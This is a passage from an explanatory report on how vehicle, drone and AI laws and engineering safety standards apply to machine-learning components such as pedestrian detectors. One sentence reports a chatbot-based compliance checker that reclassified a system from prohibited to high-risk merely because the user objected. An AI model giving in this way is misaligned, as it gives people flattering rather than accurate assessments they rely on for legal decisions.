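| Encounters are ten times as frequent, and the tolerated rate is ten times lower | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Two teams acting in good faith could therefore start from the same phrase and set targets that differ by a factor of a thousand. Proving that a detector meets any of these targets is a separate problem.

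### What driving laws mean by "safe"

Nolte and colleagues, six vehicle engineers and a legal scholar, examined how laws on automated driving use the words "safety" and "risk". They compared UN Regulation No. 157, the EU's implementing regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426), German law and the UK Act. For each, they asked whether safety is absolute (no risk at all) or relative (a tolerable level of risk), and which causes of danger and kinds of harm the text covers. None of the laws clearly defines either word, so the researchers had to infer the meaning from context.

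The UN and EU texts consistently treat safety as relative. Both acknowledge that some risk will remain and use human driving as the benchmark. The researchers found smaller flaws. Only the EU text ties the benchmark to the system's operating conditions. The UN definition of functional safety covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while the EU version omits "electric/electronic" and so, read literally, covers malfunctions of every kind.

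Germany's implementing regulation for autonomous vehicles (AFGBV) contradicts itself. It states that their operation must not endanger life and limb, and that the authority must revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule them out for any vehicle on a public road, so on a literal reading these provisions would prohibit autonomous driving. But another provision allows operation in an area if the vehicle does not significantly endanger people "beyond the general risk of an impact that is typical of local road traffic".

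The contradiction affects how the miss rate is calculated. If our detector were part of an autonomous shuttle in Germany, the absolute wording would set the tolerated rate at zero, so the detector could never miss anyone. Under the relative wording, the team could use the accident rate of local traffic. An annex adds a third standard by requiring test cases suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones, not just as safe.

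Even a precise rule in the AFGBV can send engineers to the wrong standard. At intersections, the vehicle must keep the time to collision above three seconds. A manufacturer that deviates from this must carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, and the regulation names ISO 26262 as the state of the art. But ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a car that plans too tight a turn is working as built, so the problem falls under ISO 21448.

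The researchers consider the UK Act the most consistent of the four, though also generic. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This leaves room to weigh safety against mobility. But the UK had not yet issued detailed rules when they wrote, which makes consistency easier to achieve.

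This analysis concerns only wording. The review reports no case in which an authority withdrew a permit based on the literal reading, and German officials presumably do not apply that reading, since they could then issue no permits. The practical harm is legal uncertainty. Manufacturers have to check their interpretation with the authorities, and the researchers warn that a court may still have to settle the matter.

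### Harmonised standards as the official remedy

The EU relies on harmonised standards to make the AI Act's abstract requirements concrete. The European Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

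A joint committee of the two bodies drafts each standard. The Commission then checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that links each legal requirement to clauses of the standard. From then on, an authority that doubts whether a system built to the standard complies has to prove that it doesn't. Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities may be biased against providers who choose to show compliance another way.

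The work is far behind schedule. The committee planned about 35 documents, and the original deadline was April 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that the first standard, EN 18286, appeared only in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

EN 18286 describes a quality management system, meaning how a provider organises its development, documentation and controls. It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC exaggerates when it writes that the standard "changes everything". Engineers who want to know what accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15 need the separate accuracy standard. Even that would apply to a pedestrian detector in a car only indirectly, through future vehicle rules. Kilian and colleagues suggest that the next version of ISO/PAS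 8800 could incorporate the Act's requirements for road vehicles.

The same researchers interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral, the German defence company Helsing, and others in mobility, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. The companies then expected about six months between the publication of the standards and the start of their duties, but they needed at least 12. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, a post about the study, puts the time needed for a single standard at 6 to 12 months. The interviewees also reported double regulation, technical hurdles, high annual costs and unequal influence in the committees. The delay is documented, but industry interests may have influenced the paper's recommendation of later deadlines, since the lead researcher, Robert Kilian, sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs an AI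 testing company.

The EU has postponed the duties. High-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. In its preamble, available on EUR-Lex, the legislators refer to the delayed preparation of standards.

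Providers of systems in the listed areas thus have between 13 and 14 months to implement EN 18286, slightly more than the minimum given in the interviews. But they will have less than a year to implement any standard the Commission cites from now on. If the committee does not deliver the standards, the Commission can adopt common specifications under the conditions in Article 41.

Even standards that arrive on time may be too abstract. Mélanie Gornet argues in a doctoral thesis that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values, such as what counts as fair, by writing in general terms. The resulting standards repeat principles without turning them into measures a company can apply. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) add technical reasons why AI is hard to standardise, including its random behaviour and dependence on data.

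A tolerated miss rate is a choice about values. If a committee set one, it would matter who took part, and Gornet and Kilian et al. both report that large companies have the most influence on such committees.

Standards are also hard to access because engineers usually have to buy them, at about €100 to €300 each. The European Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have free access to them. The standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the European Commission that December to protect their copyright.

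### Tools that turn legal text into requirements

Until the standards are published, teams interpret the law themselves. *From Obligation to Specification* reports on ten expert interviews and an online survey of 15 professionals, conducted in early 2026. Fourteen of the 15 survey respondents called the AI Act at least "rather important" for their work, but only one said their organisation had fully implemented and monitored internal requirements. Six relied on documented reviews with checklists, tables or wikis, and none had automated evidence collection. Participants were unsure how to interpret the Act's provisions in actual projects.

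Twelve respondents would let AI draft and structure requirements, but only six saw potential in using it to map the Act's obligations to their project. Most wanted error rates of no more than 10%. The researchers recruited through their own networks, and a third of the respondents worked in research, so the results are weak evidence about companies in general.

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 online checkers meant to give quick answers about compliance. They ran six invented cases, including a CV screening tool and a spam filter, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13 to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. Some hedging is justified because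 the answer can depend on facts the checker does not have, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact or explain how it would change the result.

The checkers were best at assigning a system to a risk class. Ten of the 12 covered the articles on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, with four covering Article 15. They therefore tend to leave out the articles that engineers need help with. A chatbot-based checker first classified one system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The researchers consider the checkers suitable only for early orientation and warn of a false sense of compliance. None of the six cases involved a vehicle, robot or medical device.

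*From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents Reg2Req, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to derive software requirements from laws. The model first decides whether each clause implies something that software must do. It then writes requirements for the relevant clauses, with plain-language explanations and links to the source. Nair and Anish applied the tool to all 398 clauses of the GDPR and all 574 of the AI Act.

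The first step found about 87% of the relevant clauses, averaged over both classes, but it also wrongly selected 113 clauses of the AI Act. When the developers skipped this step and had the model write requirements directly, another AI model rated the results about one point lower for correctness on a five-point scale.

Six requirements engineers rated the 1,091 requirements that the full tool produced. Their ratings for the AI Act averaged 4.45 out of 5 for completeness but only 3.54 for correctness. The tool did worst with exceptions and conditions. One requirement read "The system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which repeats the law without translating it into a concrete requirement.

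In a separate study, 25 practitioners answered questions before and after seeing the explanations, which significantly improved their understanding of the requirements and their confidence in acting on them. All 25 said they would use the tool as a starting point. However, correctness was the tool's weakest score, and confidence is only useful if the requirement is right. Neither the practitioners nor the six raters needed legal training to take part. By design, the tool also does little to make requirements less abstract, because its requirements apply to any system and its first step excludes legal interpretation. A team building a pedestrian detector could learn from it that the law requires accuracy, but not how much accuracy the detector needs.

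Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated TERE4AI, a tool that tailors requirements to a specific system. It stores the AI Act as a network of provisions and extracts facts about the system from the system's documentation. A person can correct these facts before fixed rules determine the risk level. An AI model then writes requirements that cite the provisions they are based on.

The researchers tried TERE4AI on a system that ranks job applicants and on one that outlines organs and other structures in medical scans. TERE4AI generated 250 requirements, and five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37. A majority judged all 37 to be correct and complete, 35 to be clear, and 36 to be specific to the system. But at least 95% of the scores on each criterion were 4 or 5, so the scores can't be used to tell good requirements from mediocre ones. The experts were not lawyers, and they judged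 whether each requirement matched the provisions it cited, not whether TERE4AI had chosen the right provisions.

They also disagreed about how the law applies to the medical tool. Three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell. All five had the same documentation and the same Act, so this is the kind of disagreement that critics of abstract rules predict, and it affects whether the product may be sold.

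Some of the experts noted that subjective wording in the generated requirements left unclear how much a provider has to do and how to verify it. A team using such a tool for a pedestrian detector would still have to choose the tolerated rate and estimate the number of critical encounters itself.

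## Missing rules and overlapping rules

A regulatory gap exists when no rule fits the case, whereas a vague rule gives engineers something to interpret. A team can tell the two apart by looking for a provision that addresses the point in dispute. UN Regulation No. 152 has no provision on training images, so a carmaker that wants to know how many photographs of children its detector needs has found a gap. A rule that conflicts with existing practice is not a gap. A team that retrains its detector every week and must repeat the track tests each time understands what the rule requires.

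### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes no rule fits the whole product. Expert groups that screened the UN's vehicle regulations for driverless use concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own vehicle categories, according to *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The maker of a robot that carries groceries along the pavement may first have to find out which authority is responsible for it.

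In other cases the rules cover the product but omit a property, such as learned behaviour. EU drone law limits a drone's weight and, for some classes, its speed, but neither limit helps to judge a network that has learned to pick a landing spot. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty to three common assumptions in certification: that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change during the system's lifetime. A system that keeps learning violates the last assumption, because its new behaviour can become a hazard. Networks that have stopped learning also cause problems. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a US workshop of 47 drone experts, warns that a network may respect a constraint throughout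 training but violate it in an unfamiliar situation.

Finally, a rule may assume a human operator. For example, a required warning light is only useful if someone looks at it. Engineers could comply by fitting the light in a driverless car, but nobody would be any safer. This is a gap rather than a conflict, because no rule covers noticing the fault and reacting to it once software takes over those tasks from the driver.

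### Does a gap block compliance?

Without a rule, it seems nobody can prove compliance. The usual reply is that some law always applies. For example, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause.

A gap in the rules does not free a manufacturer from responsibility, which fits the way many products reach the European market. *Towards Comprehensive Legislative Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems Testing* (Nguyen, Knockaert and colleagues, 2024) explains that a manufacturer can often assess its own product before affixing the CE mark, which declares conformity with EU law. Such a manufacturer can write its own safety argument and start selling. Authorities may discover a problem only later and then withdraw the product.

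But general law has gaps. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover software sold without a physical product. Legislators left such software out of the regulation's definition of a product. They included it in the revised Product Liability Directive at about the same time, but liability law applies only after someone has been hurt. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers standalone software, but it deals with cybersecurity, so a program that harms people while working as designed could still comply with it.

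Missing rules are a more basic problem for cars and aircraft, because an authority that must approve a vehicle before sale needs a rule to approve it against. General law can forbid unsafe vehicles, but it doesn't provide such a rule. Some legal systems handle this with exemptions. Aniculaesei (2026), in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, describes an "experimental clause" in German aviation law that allowed exemptions for drone flights and provided a legal basis for real-world test areas.

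A gap in the rules matters less where local or national rules already allow deployment. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, although no global regulation for such cars existed. Manufacturers still feared that other countries would block vehicles developed for one market. A gap therefore blocks compliance where the law requires prior approval and offers no exemption. Elsewhere, the manufacturer can deploy the system but has to define "safe" itself and may later have to defend that definition in court.

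### Drone rules that approve the flight

The EU's detailed drone rules still leave a gap for software engineers. They divide flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight belong to the Open category and need no authorisation. The Certified category covers flights that carry people or dangerous goods, and it requires both the drone and its operator to be certified. Demanding commercial flights mostly fall into the Specific category, between these two.

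A company that wants to inspect power lines with a drone flying beyond the pilot's sight has three routes to approval in the Specific category. If the flight matches a standard scenario, the company can declare that it complies. One scenario allows flights over a controlled, sparsely populated area at up to 120 metres. The drone may fly up to two kilometres away if an observer watches the airspace, or one kilometre otherwise. It may weigh no more than 25 kg and must have certain built-in features, including a way to terminate the flight. If no scenario fits, the company can use a ready-made risk assessment from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If none of those fits either, it must carry out its own, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method.

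These rules set where, how high and over whom the company may fly. Aniculaesei, a software engineering researcher, compared them with the aircraft standard DO-178C and the car standard ISO 26262. Both standards use assurance levels to set how rigorously engineers must specify, write and test software, and both require engineers to trace safety objectives to the finished code. Neither the drone rules nor the international drone standards in the study define a comparable development process. The industry document DO-344 collects safety objectives for drones, but it is not a binding development standard. A team can therefore have permission to fly without knowing how thoroughly to test the software that chooses a landing spot.

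Aniculaesei proposes deriving software requirements from the conditions of approval. For example, engineers could turn the 120-metre ceiling into a requirement that the drone never fly higher, then set a lower limit in the software to allow for altimeter errors and gusts. They would have to record their assumptions about both. The ceiling is easy to translate because it is already a number. A condition that the drone avoid bystanders would leave engineers to decide how reliably it must recognise them.

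The study analyses documents, so it does not establish that approved drones are unsafe. Some of the gap may be sensible, because a full aircraft-software process would be excessive for a light drone over an empty field. The gap matters most for heavier drones in the Specific category that fly near people. Earlier research that Aniculaesei reviews also found weaknesses in SORA for operations with several drones and for emergency landings in cities.

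### What Fisher and colleagues asked of regulators

Drone law also assumes a remote pilot, and Aniculaesei cites a study by Nawaz that questions whether this assumption suits drones that increasingly fly themselves. When a trained person operates a machine, rule-makers can leave many requirements unwritten. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and would notice if a wing came off. Fisher and colleagues point out that no requirement tells the operator to keep checking for both wings, so engineers have to think of this check themselves when software replaces the pilot.

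The researchers asked regulators to extend the rules to cover decisions as well as sensors and physical operation. They said regulators should set out which rules the system must obey, what results it should produce, and what it must never do, even if that seems too obvious to mention. Regulators should also specify how much work the system has to handle. Otherwise, an automated air traffic controller could keep planes apart by grounding them all. A minimum level of traffic or a maximum waiting time would rule this out. The researchers also wanted requirements that engineers can assign to particular components, and fewer, better coordinated standards.

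They suggest looking for the unwritten requirements in the licence that a human needs for the same job. Engineers list what the licensing process tests and what it takes for granted, then find ways to assess both in software. They recommend tests in realistic scenarios because a written exam would be useless for software, which can store every answer without being able to apply any of them. For a pedestrian detector, the things taken for granted are probably more important. A driving examiner checks eyesight and knowledge of the rules but assumes that the candidate would recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, an ability that someone has to test if a detector takes over from the driver.

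The method should also identify situations in which breaking a rule is right. A drone that is about to crash, for example, should leave its permitted area and come down on empty ground rather than stay inside and hit people. Human operators learn such priorities, but a regulator or an engineer has to write them down for software. The proposal depends on there being a licence, so it is less useful for a pavement delivery robot, because people don't need a licence to carry groceries.

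### The UN regulation on automated driving

Legislators have adopted several rules for automated vehicles since 2020, including the EU, German and UK laws described earlier. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum voted on matching rules under two international agreements. The 1958 agreement lets manufacturers sell vehicles approved in one member country in the others. According to CTV News, more than half of its 62 parties voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition.

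The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026, although news reports described the rules as adopted. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft, with the provisional number 185. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object within six months, by the end of January 2027. That many objections seem unlikely after a unanimous vote.

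The rules require manufacturers to provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, and monitor vehicles in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version under the 1998 agreement, testing must combine simulation, test tracks and public roads. The drafters chose to rely more on these processes and a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, as a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains.

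The rules now cover the whole driving task, including decisions a driver used to make, which meets one of Fisher and colleagues' requests. The researchers also wanted more precise requirements, but the drafters wrote more general ones, with good reason, since no list of tests could cover everything a driver meets on the road. Much of what was missing is therefore covered only in abstract terms, and each manufacturer will have to work out what "no unreasonable risk" requires. The drafters are preparing a guidance document to help with this, and had a revised version to consider in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

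Human drivers brake for a horse and ignore a fly without needing a definition, but this kind of knowledge is hard to write down. In May 2026, for example, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

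Older regulations also need changes because they assume a driver. By June 2026 the expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations, on matters such as user roles and passenger monitoring. They were still working on marker lamps and on crash protection for one vehicle category. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, accordingly treats the June decision as the start of an evolving framework.

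### Five laws and one delivery drone

The opposite problem is that several regulations can apply to the same system. *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation* (Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) compares five EU laws by applying them to an AI-enabled power plant, a drone delivery service and an AI system that supports doctors' decisions. It concludes that all five could be relevant in each case, sometimes only under certain conditions.

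A company that builds and flies its own delivery drones probably falls under the NIS 2 Directive as an operator, since the directive covers the cybersecurity of organisations in sectors such as transport and postal services. As a manufacturer, it must also follow the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, unless the drone is exempt because it is certified under EU aviation law. The Radio Equipment Directive applies to the drone's radio link. The Cybersecurity Act offers voluntary certificates, and the AI Act may affect the navigation software. The table compares the main duties under the first two laws.

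| Duty | As operator (NIS 2) | As manufacturer (Cyber Resilience Act) | How they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Covers the organisation | Covers the product | Much of the analysis can serve both |
| Access control | Required, with multi-factor authentication where appropriate | Required in the product | Largely coincide |
| Suppliers | Manage security risks from suppliers | Check third-party components and list the software in the product | The list can serve both |
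| Availability | Backups and disaster recovery | Essential functions must withstand attacks | Separate work |
| First reports | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 | Same | Deadlines coincide |
| Final report | One month | One month for incidents, 14 days for vulnerabilities | Deadlines diverge |
| Staff training | Required | Not required | Only the operator's duty |

Suppose an attacker brings down a drone by exploiting a flaw in its control software. The company can use the same facts for its first reports under both laws. It then has to file a final report on the incident as an operator, another as a manufacturer, and a third, due sooner, on the flaw. As a manufacturer, it reports to the national computer security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and as an operator it may also have to inform another national authority.

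Certification creates similar duplication. In the researchers' interpretation, a Cybersecurity Act certificate can help show conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but it does not fulfil the company's duties under the Radio Equipment Directive or NIS 2. They suggest designing the drone with separate parts for functions covered by different laws, such as the radio and the AI, so that assessors can examine each on its own.

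These duties have different deadlines, recipients and certificates, but in all three cases the company can still fulfil all of them. The study therefore gives good reason to expect extra work, though the researchers compared legal texts and did not measure companies' actual workload. A more serious conflict could arise if one law required a quick security fix while an approval authority had to check the changed software first.

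### Why the AI Act treats cars and medical devices differently

Canavese and colleagues expect the drone's navigation software to fall directly under the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is doubtful because the Act's Annex I divides product laws into two sections. As Nannini and colleagues explain, Section A contains laws based on the EU's common product-safety framework, the one behind the CE mark. Section B contains other laws, including those on motor vehicles, unmanned aircraft, trains and ships.

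Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 9 to 15 are not among them. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 into account when it writes certain future rules for vehicles and aircraft. According to the preamble, this avoids interfering with the approval and enforcement systems those sectors already have.

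The Medical Device Regulation is in Section A, so Articles 9 to 15 apply directly to a device with AI if it needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under device law, so the manufacturer does not need a second one. The July 2026 amendment kept this arrangement for medical devices.

Two similar networks can therefore face different rules. From August 2028, the developer of a network that finds tumours in scans must meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement, but a carmaker whose network finds pedestrians in camera images need not meet a corresponding requirement until the Commission adds one to vehicle law. Avoiding overlap between the two laws may leave a gap until then.

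For the clinical system, Canavese and colleagues correctly note that medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act but that the hospital's other digital equipment may not be. They also correctly classify the system as high risk, but apparently for the wrong reason. They cite a provision on access to public benefits and services, whereas the usual basis would be the system's status as a medical device. Such errors in a specialist comparison suggest that a small engineering team would struggle too. Nguyen and colleagues list finding the relevant legal text as a separate challenge.

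### Rules that assess a fixed product

Even a team that has found every applicable law may be unable to classify its system under them. Nannini and colleagues studied AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software. The law classifies an agent by its intended purpose, but the provider of a general-purpose agent may not know whether customers will use it to summarise meetings or screen job applicants. The provider can exclude high-risk uses or design for the strictest rules it can foresee.

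Changes after sale are harder to deal with. Under the Commission's guide to EU product law, a software change creates a new product, which needs a new assessment, if three conditions hold. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate. It must also create a different hazard or a greater risk, and someone must then sell the changed product or put it into service.

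Suppose a hospital uses an agent to summarise patient records. Over several months, the agent accumulates memories, combines its tools in new ways, and starts to suggest diagnoses. The first two conditions probably hold, but the third is unclear because nobody has sold or installed anything new. The change also did not happen on any particular day. The AI Act's own definition of a substantial modification handles this case somewhat better because it does not require a new sale. It covers unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, but the provider still has to notice them.

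Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers who cannot trace such drift cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU, because they could not demonstrate accuracy or effective human oversight. They call this the current legal position, but the July 2026 amendment has since postponed the high-risk duties. The argument also does not apply to every learned system. A pedestrian detector whose network stays fixed after approval may perform badly on a new street, but it does not acquire new functions on its own.

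## Standards written for hand-coded software, applied to machine learning

ISO 26262 and DO-178C cover a pedestrian detector whose network stays fixed after approval, but the committees that wrote them had hand-written code in mind. Because nobody can test software in every possible situation, both standards require engineers to develop it with enough rigour to make a dangerous error acceptably unlikely. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls this the safety assurance principle.

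The standards require more rigour when the danger is greater. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. DO-178C grades aircraft software from Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could be catastrophic.

### From a requirement to tested code

Under both standards, engineers refine each requirement level by level. "The car shall brake for pedestrians" becomes a requirement on the software, then a design for each unit of the program, then code. At every step, they check the new level against the one above it and record the links between them. They also read through the code, then test the single units, the assembled software and finally the whole system. Engineers call this process the V-model because it is drawn as a V, with the design stages going down one side and the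 tests going up the other.

They also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that the tests produced. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. SMIRK, for example, brakes only if the detector reports a pedestrian, the second model accepts the image, and the hand-written rules flag nothing as impossible. Four tests are enough for this decision, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails each time. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", at least one of the four would make the car brake wrongly and expose the mistake.

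### Which demands still make sense for the detector

The hand-written parts of SMIRK fit this scheme well. The table goes through the main demands for the learned detector.

| Demand | Applied to the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and top-level safety requirements | Missed pedestrians and ghost braking are hazards however the software works | Makes sense |
| Tests of interfaces and computing resources | Engineers can check the image format, memory use and response time | Makes sense |
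| Test conditions close to real use | The network may have learned quirks of the simulator or camera | Makes sense, and matters more than for ordinary code |
| Statement and branch coverage | A few images exercise nearly all the code | Met without showing anything |
| Coding guidelines | They apply to the program that runs the network, not to the learned numbers | Met without showing much |
| Complete specification of each unit | Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like | Cannot be met |
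| Review by reading | Nobody can read a pedestrian out of millions of numbers | Cannot be met |
| Removal of every known software error | Some test images will always fail | Cannot be met |

Coverage is easy to achieve because the code that runs a network is short and repetitive. In each layer, it multiplies the inputs by learned numbers, called weights, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. A single picture of an empty field can execute most of these lines and produce both outcomes of the comparison with zero. A network with random weights would achieve the same coverage, although it could not tell a pedestrian from a tree. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the tests activate. But an active unit, unlike an executed branch, does not correspond to a decision that an engineer wrote down.

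The coverage rule illustrates the difference between a conflict and a gap. It conflicts with existing practice because it applies to the detector and forces engineers to carry out and document a measurement that gives them no information about its detection performance. The first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, also had a gap because it had no rule on which images a training set must contain. Exempting neural networks from the coverage rule would have removed the conflict but left the training images unregulated. Demands that engineers cannot meet, such as reading the weights, are more serious conflicts because the team has to persuade an assessor to accept another method or give up the network.

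### The early analyses of ISO 26262

Researchers at the University of Waterloo examined the software part of the 2011 edition when carmakers were starting to rely on neural networks. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that about 40% of the 34 techniques the standard lists for single units of code did not apply to learned components at all. One is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a network. The researchers recommended that the standard state the purpose of such techniques, here to make the software easier to understand, and let engineers achieve it by other means.

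Their deeper objection was that a training set covers only its examples, whereas a specification covers every case, including those nobody has thought of. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as Salay and colleagues' suggestion that a pedestrian must be under nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, or SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki extended the analysis to all 83 methods they counted in the software part. They calculated what share of them survives when a component lacks a specification or when people cannot interpret it:

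S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is the ASIL and *m* runs over the methods of one kind. C is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if not. R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The table gives the averages over the four ASILs. "Verification" means reviews and analyses of the design and code, and "testing" means running the software.

| Component | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
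|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but it cannot leave more methods usable than either problem does alone. At most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would therefore remain, unless partial specifications made some usable again. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of each method.

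They also drafted new requirements, under which engineers would first have to justify using machine learning at all. Engineers would have to specify the data and show that the features the model relies on are causally related to its output. For example, a pedestrian detector must not depend on an image's average brightness, even though brightness may correlate with pedestrians in a particular dataset. Engineers would also have to check why a test succeeded, since a detector that had learned to recognise zebra crossings instead of pedestrians could still pass many tests.

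### What ISO/PAS 8800 added and left open

The second edition of ISO 26262, issued in 2018, did not resolve the conflict over known errors. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed and won approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. They think the standard's biggest limitation is its principle that engineers resolve every error they find. If a system must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, intensive testing will always turn up violations. Engineers can retrain the network on the images it got wrong, but the new version may then fail on images that the old one handled. ISO 26262 tolerates a very low rate of hardware failure because nobody can eliminate random faults, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, but it makes no such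 allowance for known software errors.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It focuses more on the data and tools that produce the network than on the code, so it addresses the gap on training data for companies that choose to follow it.

However, Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests this step for highly automated cars but is vague about how to do it. In the earlier example, a team derived a limit of one missed encounter in 10,000. ISO/PAS 8800 can guide the team's work towards that limit, but the team has to derive the limit without it.

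The same researchers see less of a problem when a driver supervises the car. A lane-keeping system can have a simple limiter that prevents violent steering, and the driver can correct milder errors. This works less well for SMIRK, because the driver cannot correct ghost braking and a cap on braking force would weaken the emergency stops the system is designed for.

Werling and colleagues offer their own framework as the remedy, so they have a reason to stress what the standards lack. The approval also suggests that a large carmaker can get past the missing step by developing its own statistical methods, though a small supplier would find that much harder.

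### Requirements debt in perception systems

Even a good specification goes out of date. Requirements debt consists of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team will have to fix later, usually at greater cost. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about how the requirements for automotive perception systems change and what effects the changes have. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between March and June 2025. Two people coded the transcripts independently and agreed well, with a score of 0.8 out of 1.

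The study describes several ways in which debt builds up. In what the researchers call semantic drift, the network acquires abilities that the documents do not mention. For example, if SMIRK's developers trained the detector to predict where a pedestrian will walk, they would need to specify how far ahead and how reliably, so that testers had something to test against. Debt also grows if the team switches to a camera with a different range or resolution but postpones the necessary recalibration of the software that combines camera and radar data. One interviewee said that tests which once came only from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now vary from country to country, so carmakers must maintain several versions of their requirements.

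A machine learning engineer at Cruise said that a new version may do worse in some respect if this is "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". That is a sensible way to develop a network, but it is hard to reconcile with a standard that calls for engineers to remove every known error.

The interviews are good evidence that requirements change faster than documents, but weaker evidence of the consequences. Saeeda and Abraham did not measure the debt or trace it to a delayed approval, and they base several of their mechanisms on only one or two quotations. They base their finding that new computing methods make old verification results obsolete on a remark about quantum computers. They report 13 companies, but only 11 appear in their list of interviewees. Their recommendation that companies keep a register of overdue checks seems reasonable, but they did not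 try it out.

### EASA's draft rules and the joint aviation standard

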